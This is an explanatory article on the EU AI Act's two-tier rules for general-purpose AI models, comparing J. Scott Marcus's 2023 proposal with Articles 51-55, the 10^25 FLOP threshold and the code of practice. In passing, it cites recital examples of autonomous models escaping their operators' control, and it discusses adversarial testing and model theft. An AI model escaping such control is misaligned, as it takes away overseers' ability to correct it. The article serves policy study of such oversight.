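# J. Scott Marcus on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI and systemic risk

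## What are the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, and what has J. Scott Marcus written about them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. Every provider of such a model has some duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. J. Scott Marcus is an economist and engineer who writes on EU digital policy. His July 2023 analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, argued for a two-tier scheme while the Act was still a draft.

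Marcus came to the subject from telecommunications. According to Bruegel's profile *J. Scott Marcus*, he was chief technology officer of Genuity (GTE Internetworking), which ran one of the world's largest internet backbones. From 2001 to 2005 he advised the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, on internet technology, and in 2004 it lent him to the European Commission. He then spent ten years as a director at the consulting arm of WIK, a German research institute for the economics of regulated networks. He was a senior fellow at Bruegel when he wrote about the draft Act. CEPS's profile *J. Scott Marcus* now lists him as an associate senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), another Brussels think tank, and as a part-time professor at the European University Institute. EU telecoms regulators put their heaviest obligations on operators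 with significant market power, so he was probably very familiar with the idea that more powerful firms should have heavier duties. In 2023, however, he cited a newer precedent, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online services that puts its strictest duties on very large platforms and search engines.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, such as social scoring. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams and loan applicants. The third covers uses with limited risk, and the fourth covers the many remaining uses, which carry little or no risk.

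A general-purpose model has no single use, so this scheme cannot classify it. The Act therefore treats the model separately from any product that contains it. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply to the model itself, however it is later used. A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot can thus come under both sets of rules.

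Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the provider releases it. As a rough guide in the recitals (the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs), a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, by having it predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. A model that handles only text or only images can still qualify if the medium is flexible enough, and so can one that a developer has tuned for a particular field. Successive stages in the development of one model do not count as separate models.

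The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for money or for free. The chapter applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers American and Chinese developers as soon as they offer a model in the EU. A firm that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new model. The Commission conceded in its answers that deciding when this happens is difficult and could have large economic consequences, since so many organisations fine-tune models that others have made.

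Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the many products built on it. Examples in the recitals include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous models that escape their operators' control.

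The definition of high-impact therefore depends on the state of the art, and the Commission accepts that the set of models in the upper tier may change as technology advances and society adapts to it. In principle, a model could leave the tier without changing, because newer models had overtaken it. A model can enter the tier in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds a threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model whose impact is equivalent.

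Some legal scholars and commentators think the concept of systemic risk is too loose for the role the Act gives it. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled regulatory idea when both engineers and governance specialists still dispute it. The article adds that the term echoes the worries of AI safety researchers, but that the Act leaves out their more basic concepts, such as alignment and control. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about these models, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. Both have a point about the wording, but how much it matters depends on the provider. A company whose model is far above the compute threshold knows that it is in the upper tier and has to work out which risks to assess, whereas a company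 below the threshold cannot tell from the definition alone whether the Commission might designate its model.

Providers in the lower tier must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source models. Providers in the upper tier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers in both tiers. This makes supervision of models more centralised than supervision of AI systems, which is mostly done by national authorities.

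### From the 2021 proposal to enforcement

None of this was in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which assigned each AI application to a risk category according to its intended use. Marcus traces this structure to EU product liability law, which assumes that a product has a single, well-defined purpose. That assumption did not hold for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which became the most prominent AI product in the world.

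The European Parliament, which amends and adopts EU laws jointly with the Council of national governments, responded in 2023 with amendments on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The amendments would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models, and supply documentation to the firms that built on them. Marcus wrote about the amendments in July 2023, five months before the final agreement.

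Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on that agreement, examines whether the new rules depart from the risk-based approach of the original proposal. They do in one respect, because a model's tier depends on the model itself rather than on how it is used. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, describes the outcome as a parallel regime added alongside the original one. It regards compute thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works inside.

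The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most provisions started to apply later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The bans came first, in February 2025. The duties for providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, began in August 2026.

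By then the EU had already amended the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI" to fix implementation problems and lighten the regulatory burden (Niestadt 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). In May 2026 Parliament and Council agreed on a version that kept the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach (Fazlioglu 2026, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian communications regulator (AKOS 2026, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

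### What Marcus has published

The July 2023 analysis is the only text in which Marcus deals with these models at any length. He called the 2021 proposal "a poor fit" for foundation models. He considered Parliament's amendments positive steps, but found them short on detail and feared they would be too burdensome. He argued that applying every duty in full to every provider might impede innovation and would entrench the leading firms, among which he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He proposed that only providers of "systemic foundation models" should have the full set of duties. Other providers would still have to identify risks, test and document, but with less rigorous testing and verification. The list of systemic models could change as the market developed, and the Commission could remove models from it.

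On matters outside the two tiers, he wanted the Act to settle when developers may train on copyrighted work and when they owe royalties. He left open whether outside experts should audit the most important models, and suggested mandatory incident reporting as a possible alternative. He also called for internationally agreed benchmarks and for providers to spend heavily on safety and security. He warned that without such changes the EU risked handicapping its own developers while still failing to establish adequate safeguards.

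Marcus uses "systemic" in a slightly different sense from the Act. He argued for treating "systemically important" models differently because their developers tend to be larger and can better afford compliance, and because a lapse by a small firm with few customers does far less damage. Both reasons concern the size of the provider and its market, whereas the Act's definition starts from what the most capable models can do. The two approaches will often cover the same companies, since the most capable models are expensive to train. But a small laboratory with a very powerful model would clearly fit the Act's definition and only marginally fit Marcus's reasons.

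After July 2023 his relevant publications are these:

- April 2024: Marcus (2024), in *Digital aspects of the EU Single Market*, a CEPS paper of which he is sole author, reviews barriers to cross-border trade and services. It mentions the AI Act among several new digital laws and judges it "much too soon" to say whether member states will apply them consistently.
- May 2024: Marcus and Rossi (2024), in *Strengthening EU digital competitiveness*, study why Europe has produced no digital champions to rival those of the United States and China. Regulatory burden is one of the causes they examine, together with weak capital markets and a shortage of skills.
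- June 2024: Bruegel's *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024), with Kai Zenner and Kamil Sekut, catalogues EU digital laws and the bodies that carry them out. Its introduction has a few remarks on the AI Act in its final form.
- July 2024: Marcus (2024), in *Europe can produce its own tech giants*, an opinion piece for Euronews, blames a lack of venture capital for the failure of European start-ups to grow. It does not mention the AI Act.
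- September 2024: Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* (2024), with Sekut, counts EU laws as a crude measure of burden. Digital laws in force rose from seven in 2000 to 88 in 2024. The AI Act does not come up by name.
- July 2025: Zenner, Marcus and Sekut (2025), in *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments for the digital world*, bring the Bruegel catalogue up to date for CEPS.
- August 2025: Zenner and Marcus (2025), in *The top 20 digital laws that all digital policy experts should know*, cut the catalogue down to a list of essentials, also for CEPS.

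Marcus comes closest to commenting on the law as adopted in the June 2024 dataset. He and his co-authors count the AI Act among the four most important digital laws of the 2019–2024 term. They expect "a large amount of secondary legislation", including guidelines and codes of practice, to specify the Act further, and they favour more centralised enforcement of EU digital law generally. They do not discuss the two tiers there.

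One of those co-authors, Zenner, advised Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, while Parliament was negotiating the Act. The biographies in Zenner and colleagues list Zenner as Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser. Marcus thanked Zenner for feedback on the July 2023 analysis and cited a forthcoming paper of his for possible ways to identify systemic models. Ideas could therefore have passed between Marcus and the people drafting the law, in either direction, but this does not establish that Marcus influenced the final scheme. The DSA had already made a two-tier law familiar in Brussels, and several people could have borrowed from it independently.

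Marcus appears to have published nothing of his own on the final rules for general-purpose models, and he does not seem to have commented on them in the press. His opinion of the compute threshold and of the code of practice, the voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, is therefore unknown and can only be extrapolated from his 2023 arguments. He also does not seem to have written about the AI omnibus. In 2025 he and a co-author named Thomadakis studied a different omnibus, on corporate sustainability rules. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026) quotes the two as finding that attempt at simplification "directionally right" but hard to verify without a proper impact assessment. Bruegel published a paper on the AI Act in March 2024, *The European Union AI Act: premature or precocious regulation?*, but its page about Marcus does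 not list that paper among the works.

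## Which models should carry the heavier duties, and does a compute threshold find them?

The same language model can summarise novels or rank job applicants, so the 2021 proposal's criterion of intended use cannot determine which models should carry the heavier duties. Marcus instead considered how important a model is, roughly as EU law already did for online platforms.

### Marcus's case for two tiers

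The July 2023 Bruegel analysis quotes the DSA's principle that obligations should be "adapted to the type, size and nature" of the service. The DSA applies this principle by counting users. A platform or search engine can enter the top tier once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Marcus adopted the tiered structure without the user count, and he proposed no numerical threshold. The analogy is imperfect because a platform already has users when the Commission classifies it, but a new model has none before its release, when testing is most useful.

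Marcus wanted to separate the tiers because larger firms can better afford compliance and can do more damage. These reasons can conflict, since a firm that could do serious damage may still struggle to afford compliance. He did not want to exempt small firms altogether, because their models might still end up in high-risk products.

Marcus divided the criteria for identifying systemic models by when a regulator can know them. Data sources, training compute and the money invested are known before release. He thought these "presumably correlate somewhat" with a model's later importance and with its provider's ability to pay for compliance, but he cited no evidence. Downloads, use in downstream services and revenue become known only once the model has established itself. He also suggested considering how far a provider opens its model to outside checking, for example through open interfaces,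 open source code or a review by vetted experts. He did not say whether openness should count for or against imposing the heavier duties, but his interest in independent verification suggests he meant it to count in the provider's favour.

These criteria are only a guide to which models should carry the heavier duties. Marcus gave them no weights, and two regulators could apply them to the same model and disagree. He relied on later changes to the list to correct mistakes.

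### How Articles 51 and 52 classify a model

Article 51(2) of the Act sets the threshold for training compute at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Marcus had named compute as one criterion among several, but under the Act it is enough by itself to put a model in the upper tier, at least provisionally.

Classification then proceeds as follows, according to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions:

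1. **Estimate.** The provider estimates the model's compute before it starts a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on general data. It can do so because it has to reserve the hardware in advance.
2. **Notification.** The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model crosses the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will.
3. **Rebuttal.** The provider may present evidence that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Safety measures generally do not help, because in the Commission's view they make a systemic risk acceptable without removing it. The heavier duties apply in the meantime and end only if the Commission accepts the argument.
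4. **Designation.** The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Designation comes closest to what Marcus proposed, since it allows the Commission to weigh many factors. Annex XIII lists them: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, autonomy and access to tools, and reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption does not itself put the model in the upper tier, for which the Commission must still take a decision. Most of Marcus's criteria have a counterpart somewhere in this scheme:

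| Marcus's criterion | When it is known | Nearest counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Before release | Quality or size of the training data (Annex XIII) |
| Training compute | Before release | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; also in Annex XIII |
| Money invested | Before release | Estimated cost of training, as an indication of compute (Annex XIII) |
| Openness to outside checking | Partly before release | None for classification |
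| Downloads | After release | Number of registered end-users (Annex XIII), a rough equivalent |
| Use in downstream services | After release | Registered business users (Annex XIII) |
| Revenue | After release | None |

Marcus's list includes none of Annex XIII's criteria on capability tests, autonomy and tools, which fits his focus on the size of the provider and its market. Carey objects that Annex XIII does not explain whether the Commission must consider every criterion or how to weigh them against one another, a weakness that Marcus's list shares.

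A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can ask again six months after a refusal, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It can also change the threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not reopen the AI Act.

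This is close to the revisable list Marcus wanted, but leaving the upper tier is harder than he envisaged. Under Article 52(2), a rebuttal should succeed only "exceptionally". In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the CERRE paper on the Act's parallel regime for models, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) infer from the difference between the two procedures that lawmakers worried more about missing a risky model than about including a harmless one. Marcus worried at least as much about burdening firms unnecessarily.

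### Working out a model's compute

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

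For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three and a half times the threshold. Meta released Llama 3 models in both sizes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the larger one, Llama 3.1-405B, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and that the 70-billion version fell just under the threshold.

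A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model could also cross it without being made larger, if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

Providers may choose their own method. The Commission's guidelines offer this kind of calculation from the model's architecture, or one from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must count the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. This exclusion matters a good deal for copies of larger models.

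### How many models exceed the threshold?

No official list of models with systemic risk seems to be public yet, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. But Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office put additional questions to upper-tier providers in those requests, on 24 August 2026, so it must have a working idea of which providers are in that tier.

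The public counts come from researchers. Carey put the number at about 25 models in 2025. Epoch AI identified 33 models above the compute threshold and another 22 that were probably below it but might be above. The newest models on Epoch's list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum, and the number is probably much higher by now. But some developers on the list may not offer their models in the EU.

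Only nine of Epoch's 33 estimates have its "high-precision" label. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred compute from scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. The AI Office therefore needs developers' own records for models near the line.

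### Hard cases for Marcus's two reasons

Several of the firms with models above the threshold are small compared with Google or Microsoft. Epoch's list includes Inflection-2, from an American start-up, at almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, and two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Mistral is the kind of European challenger that Marcus did not want the Act to handicap.

His argument about affordability holds reasonably well in this case. In 2025 the European Commission cited an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and a firm that can raise that much can probably also pay some people to assess risks. But a start-up may have spent most of its capital on the training run, and compute doesn't measure how much money it has left. A fixed threshold will also become a worse guide to what firms can afford as computing gets cheaper, because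 it will include firms with less and less money.

The argument about damage is harder to defend. If Inflection has few customers, Marcus's reasoning puts it in the lower tier, while the Act presumes that it belongs in the upper one. Which tier is better depends on the kind of harm. Biased answers do more damage the more people read them, but a single user can be enough if a model helps make a biological weapon. The danger from a stolen model also doesn't depend on how many customers its provider had. Marcus warned of cyberattacks on AI laboratories and of bribes for access, but he did not consider whether these dangers might make a small provider's model a systemic risk.

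Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was widely used but fell far below the compute threshold. Meta trained its largest version, which had 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Meyers and colleagues note that, according to Meta, tens of thousands of start-ups were using or evaluating the model. On Marcus's criteria of downloads and downstream use, it would have been a strong candidate for the upper tier. Under the Act, a model below the threshold enters that tier only if the Commission designates it. The Commission might struggle to show that 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to an openly released model like Llama 2, since people can pass on copies without registering.

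An external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) supports Marcus on this point. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure reach. According to the abstract, they are concerned with risks, such as those from a model's biases, that become relevant when many people use the model, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier. They offer reach as one criterion among others, which seems right because reach is little help in judging the risk of misuse by a single person.

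Smaller copies of large models are harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's performance on many tasks with a fraction of the compute. If the provider of the large model does this itself, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as part of the original model. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but they could still belong to the upper tier if OpenAI derived them from a larger model. The guidelines don't treat a rival's distilled copy this way. Meyers and colleagues point out that such a copy may inherit the original's risks while staying below the threshold. They mention the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success many observers attribute partly to distillation. None of Epoch's 33 models is from DeepSeek.

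### Is compute the right measure?

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that it is quantifiable, and that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. The correlation is based on "scaling laws", the finding that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute. Proponents also expect more capable models to attract more users who rely on them more heavily, which would give some support to the correlation that Marcus only presumed.

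The Canadian developer Cohere disagrees. Its paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) maintains that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but Carey, who has none, similarly argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk inside critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose none. The infrastructure example is not very persuasive, because the Act's rules for AI systems already cover high-risk uses in that area. Carey's stronger point is that developers can improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The threshold counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but not the compute used to answer users.

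Meyers and colleagues also argue that once a law relies on a proxy, companies and officials spend their effort on working out whether a model meets it, and perhaps on gaming it, rather than on the risks. They think the number of users would be a better simple measure. It doesn't depend on how a model works inside, they say, and is easier to establish and harder to manipulate. It would also bring the Act closer to the DSA. But a regulator can count users only after a model is released, so a user threshold could not trigger a duty to test a dangerous new model before then.

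Capability tests have a milder form of the same problem. Another external study for the JRC proposes combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks by principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers. The Commission could then compare a model directly with the frontier, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. But developers can run such tests only once a model exists, whereas they can estimate compute while planning it. So compute makes sense as a first filter, with tests and user numbers to correct its mistakes. Articles 51 and 52 allow for this, but the Commission has not yet designated any model below the threshold, so the only correction available for now is for a provider above it to argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

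The threshold may also be too low. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the threshold, yet it is in the same tier as Mistral Large at 1.1 times. Only two of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch's list exceed 10^26. A threshold at that level would have exempted both Mistral models and Inflection-2, and would have better fitted the Act's reference to "the most advanced models". Epoch expects that regulators will have to either deal with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Meyers and colleagues are less worried, because they expect the number of providers to remain small enough for the AI Office to examine models individually and depend less on compute. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from only 12 developers, which is consistent with that expectation.

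Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers can reach a given capability with less compute each year, a model that is dangerous at 10^25 FLOP today may have an equally dangerous successor trained with less. A model can also remain dangerous after a rival trains a larger one, although society may have had time to adapt. The Commission therefore cannot use one number both to limit the upper tier to frontier models, which requires raising the threshold, and to tie the tier to a fixed level of danger, which requires lowering it.

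Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, which is before many would otherwise be certain of crossing the threshold. Their co-author Heim had defended compute thresholds in 2024. In the spring of 2026, the Commission's guidance still gave the threshold as 10^25.

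## Are the duties proportionate to the providers who bear them?

Article 28b of Parliament's 2023 draft, which The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints, would have imposed the same duties on every provider, from Google to a start-up giving its model away. Marcus proposed his lighter tier in response to that draft.

### What Marcus wanted to change

The draft duties that Marcus reviewed were risk identification (with help from independent experts), testing and documentation. He took his example of a foreseeable risk from GPT-4. Over 60 percent of websites are in English, so OpenAI knew that the training data had language biases and could foresee inaccurate and discriminatory answers. Testing would have covered qualities such as predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and the documentation would have helped downstream providers meet their own obligations.

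Marcus expected these duties to depend heavily on later standards, benchmarks and Commission guidelines, and he was right that they lacked detail. Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of predictability, interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, how easily people can correct a model) without defining those levels. It also included duties that Marcus did not list, including a quality management system and registration in an EU database.

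Marcus warned that imposing full duties on every provider would entrench the leading firms, but he conceded that others might find it very hard to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even without new rules. If so, regulation is at most a secondary cause of concentration. In a July 2025 statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter gave three examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, all from those three companies. The Act's duties had not yet begun to apply, so the companies' lead can hardly be due to the Act, although the Act could make it harder to close.

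Marcus proposed keeping the same three principles for all providers and relaxing only the testing and verification of non-systemic models. He suggested that the Commission might publish guidance on the reduced procedures, which could be much lighter but "not less than reasonably stringent". He gave no example of one, so his proposal was as vague as the draft on this point.

### Articles 53 and 55, duty by duty

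The final Act requires less of small providers than Marcus did. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for all providers of general-purpose models:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider describes the model, including how it trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and gives this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- **Information for downstream providers.** Firms that want to build on the model must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves.
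- **Copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Training summary.** The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

None of these is a general duty to look for risks. A provider has to document its testing, but Article 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, writes that Article 53 requires risk mitigation before release, but the text of the article contains no such requirement. In August 2024, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, counted 25 requirements in the general-purpose chapter and classed most as disclosures and the rest as substantive actions. Providers in the lower tier had only one substantive requirement, on copyright.

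Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. On Marcus's three principles, the schemes compare as follows:

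| Principle | Parliament's draft, all providers | Marcus, non-systemic models | Act, lower tier | Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Same principle, lighter verification | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Testing | Extensive testing, with independent experts | Reduced procedures | Document the testing process and results | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing |
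| Documentation | Extensive | Required | Required, with an open-source exemption | Required, with no open-source exemption |

The difference matters in a case like Marcus's GPT-4 example, such as when a small provider's model works badly in Estonian. Marcus would have required the provider to identify and reduce the problem. Under the Act, the provider only has to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's limitations, and a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model then has to deal with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how organisations that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights rely on information from the system's provider, who relies in turn on the model's provider. It also finds it uncertain whether the Act would treat some discriminatory outcomes as systemic risks, particularly when they come from models behind the frontier.

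Teichmann proposes allocating duties partly according to who controls a risk and who can best foresee it. Control is a good reason to make the builder of the recruitment tool responsible for how employers use it. But the model's provider chose the training data and can best foresee a language bias. Marcus's minimum therefore seems better than the Act's on this point, provided the required tests are cheap.

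The open-source exemption widens the gap. Providers need not supply the first two kinds of documentation if they release a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. A firm that builds a high-risk product on a small open model therefore has to rely on whatever the developer has published. Parliament's draft had no such exemption. Teichmann, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, adds that it is still unclear how open a model must be to qualify. Too broad an exemption could let powerful models escape documentation, while too narrow an exemption could deter useful open releases.

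Small providers can easily come within the lower tier. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. That is a hundredth of the compute threshold for systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model has less to do, because its documentation can focus on its changes.

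The code of practice also makes some allowances for small and medium-sized firms in the upper tier. They may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office and assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee. The AI Office may also help them arrange outside testing. Marcus wanted a provider's size to influence which tier its model belonged to. Under the code, smaller firms in the upper tier mainly get less paperwork, and they must still assess and mitigate the risks.

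### Copyright

Marcus proposed that the AI Act amend the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive to settle whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted material, along with the question of royalties. The directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. In principle this exception appeared to permit training, but in practice it had not settled the issue.

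Lawmakers did not take this route. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with the existing rules, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of text and data mining. The code specifies five measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers must:

1. maintain a copyright policy;
2. collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, without getting round paywalls or using sites that the authorities list as persistent infringers;
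3. respect opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, a file that website owners use to give instructions to crawlers;
4. reduce the risk that the model produces infringing output;
5. give copyright holders a way to complain.

None of these measures sets a royalty. The training summary became simpler in one respect. Parliament's draft would have required a summary of the protected works used in training, while the final duty covers training content in general (*Who Owns the Output?*, 2025). A provider therefore does not need to work out which of its data are under copyright to write the summary.

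Much of the uncertainty Marcus complained of remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two unsettled points: which opt-outs besides robots.txt count as machine-readable, and whether the policy must cover training outside the EU. A recital says it must, but recitals are not binding. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that memorised song lyrics reproduced by a model are infringing copies. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that following the code's copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. A provider could therefore take all five measures and still lose such a case. This uncertainty is awkward for small firms because the copyright duty has no open-source exemption and is the only duty in the lower tier that requires more than disclosure.

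### Audits, incidents, security and energy

Marcus was undecided about outside audits. He wanted to draw on researchers and civil society because experts were scarce. As an alternative, he suggested mandatory incident reporting, which could have used a framework the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was preparing.

Upper-tier providers now have to report incidents by law, and those that follow the code generally need outside evaluators as well. The code's deadlines for a first report run from the moment the provider learns of its model's involvement:

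- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain breaches of fundamental rights.

Incident reporting was a common idea at the time and also appeared in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, so its adoption is not evidence of Marcus's influence.

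Bommasani and colleagues criticised the Act in 2024 for providing neither access for independent researchers nor incident reports from people other than the developers. The code partly provides both. Providers must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, including versions with minimal safety measures, and may not normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They must also tell users and downstream firms how to report incidents. But the provider chooses the evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also allows a provider to release a model without independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the provider has searched and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception reflects the shortage of experts that had worried Marcus.

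The code covers most of what he asked for on security. Providers must define the attackers they intend to keep out, including outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also protect against insiders, such as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The code does not name bribery, but an employee who sells access is clearly an insider threat. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download, because stealing it would give a thief little new. This exemption could help smaller laboratories a good deal, since their models are more likely to be behind the best open ones.

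Marcus called for heavy spending on safety and noted how little money went into research on guardrails and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The code requires managers to allocate "appropriate" staff, money and computing power to managing risk, and its recitals encourage providers to advance the state of the art, but it sets no minimum spending on research.

The final Act includes a modified form of his proposal on energy. He had called for common, internationally agreed indicators for comparing models' environmental impacts. Technical documentation must now include energy consumption, and the Commission may prescribe how to measure it so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, note that the AI Office can request this information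 but downstream providers have no right to it. A customer therefore cannot count on having the figures to choose a more efficient model. Parliament's draft would have gone further by requiring providers to use standards for reducing energy use.

### What does compliance cost?

The Future Society made the most detailed estimate of compliance costs, for Parliament's draft. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months of internal evaluation, plus an external evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The total came to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (1.34% of the investment in the model), €1.0 million at 10^25 (0.42%) and €1.4 million at 10^26 (0.07%). The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules.

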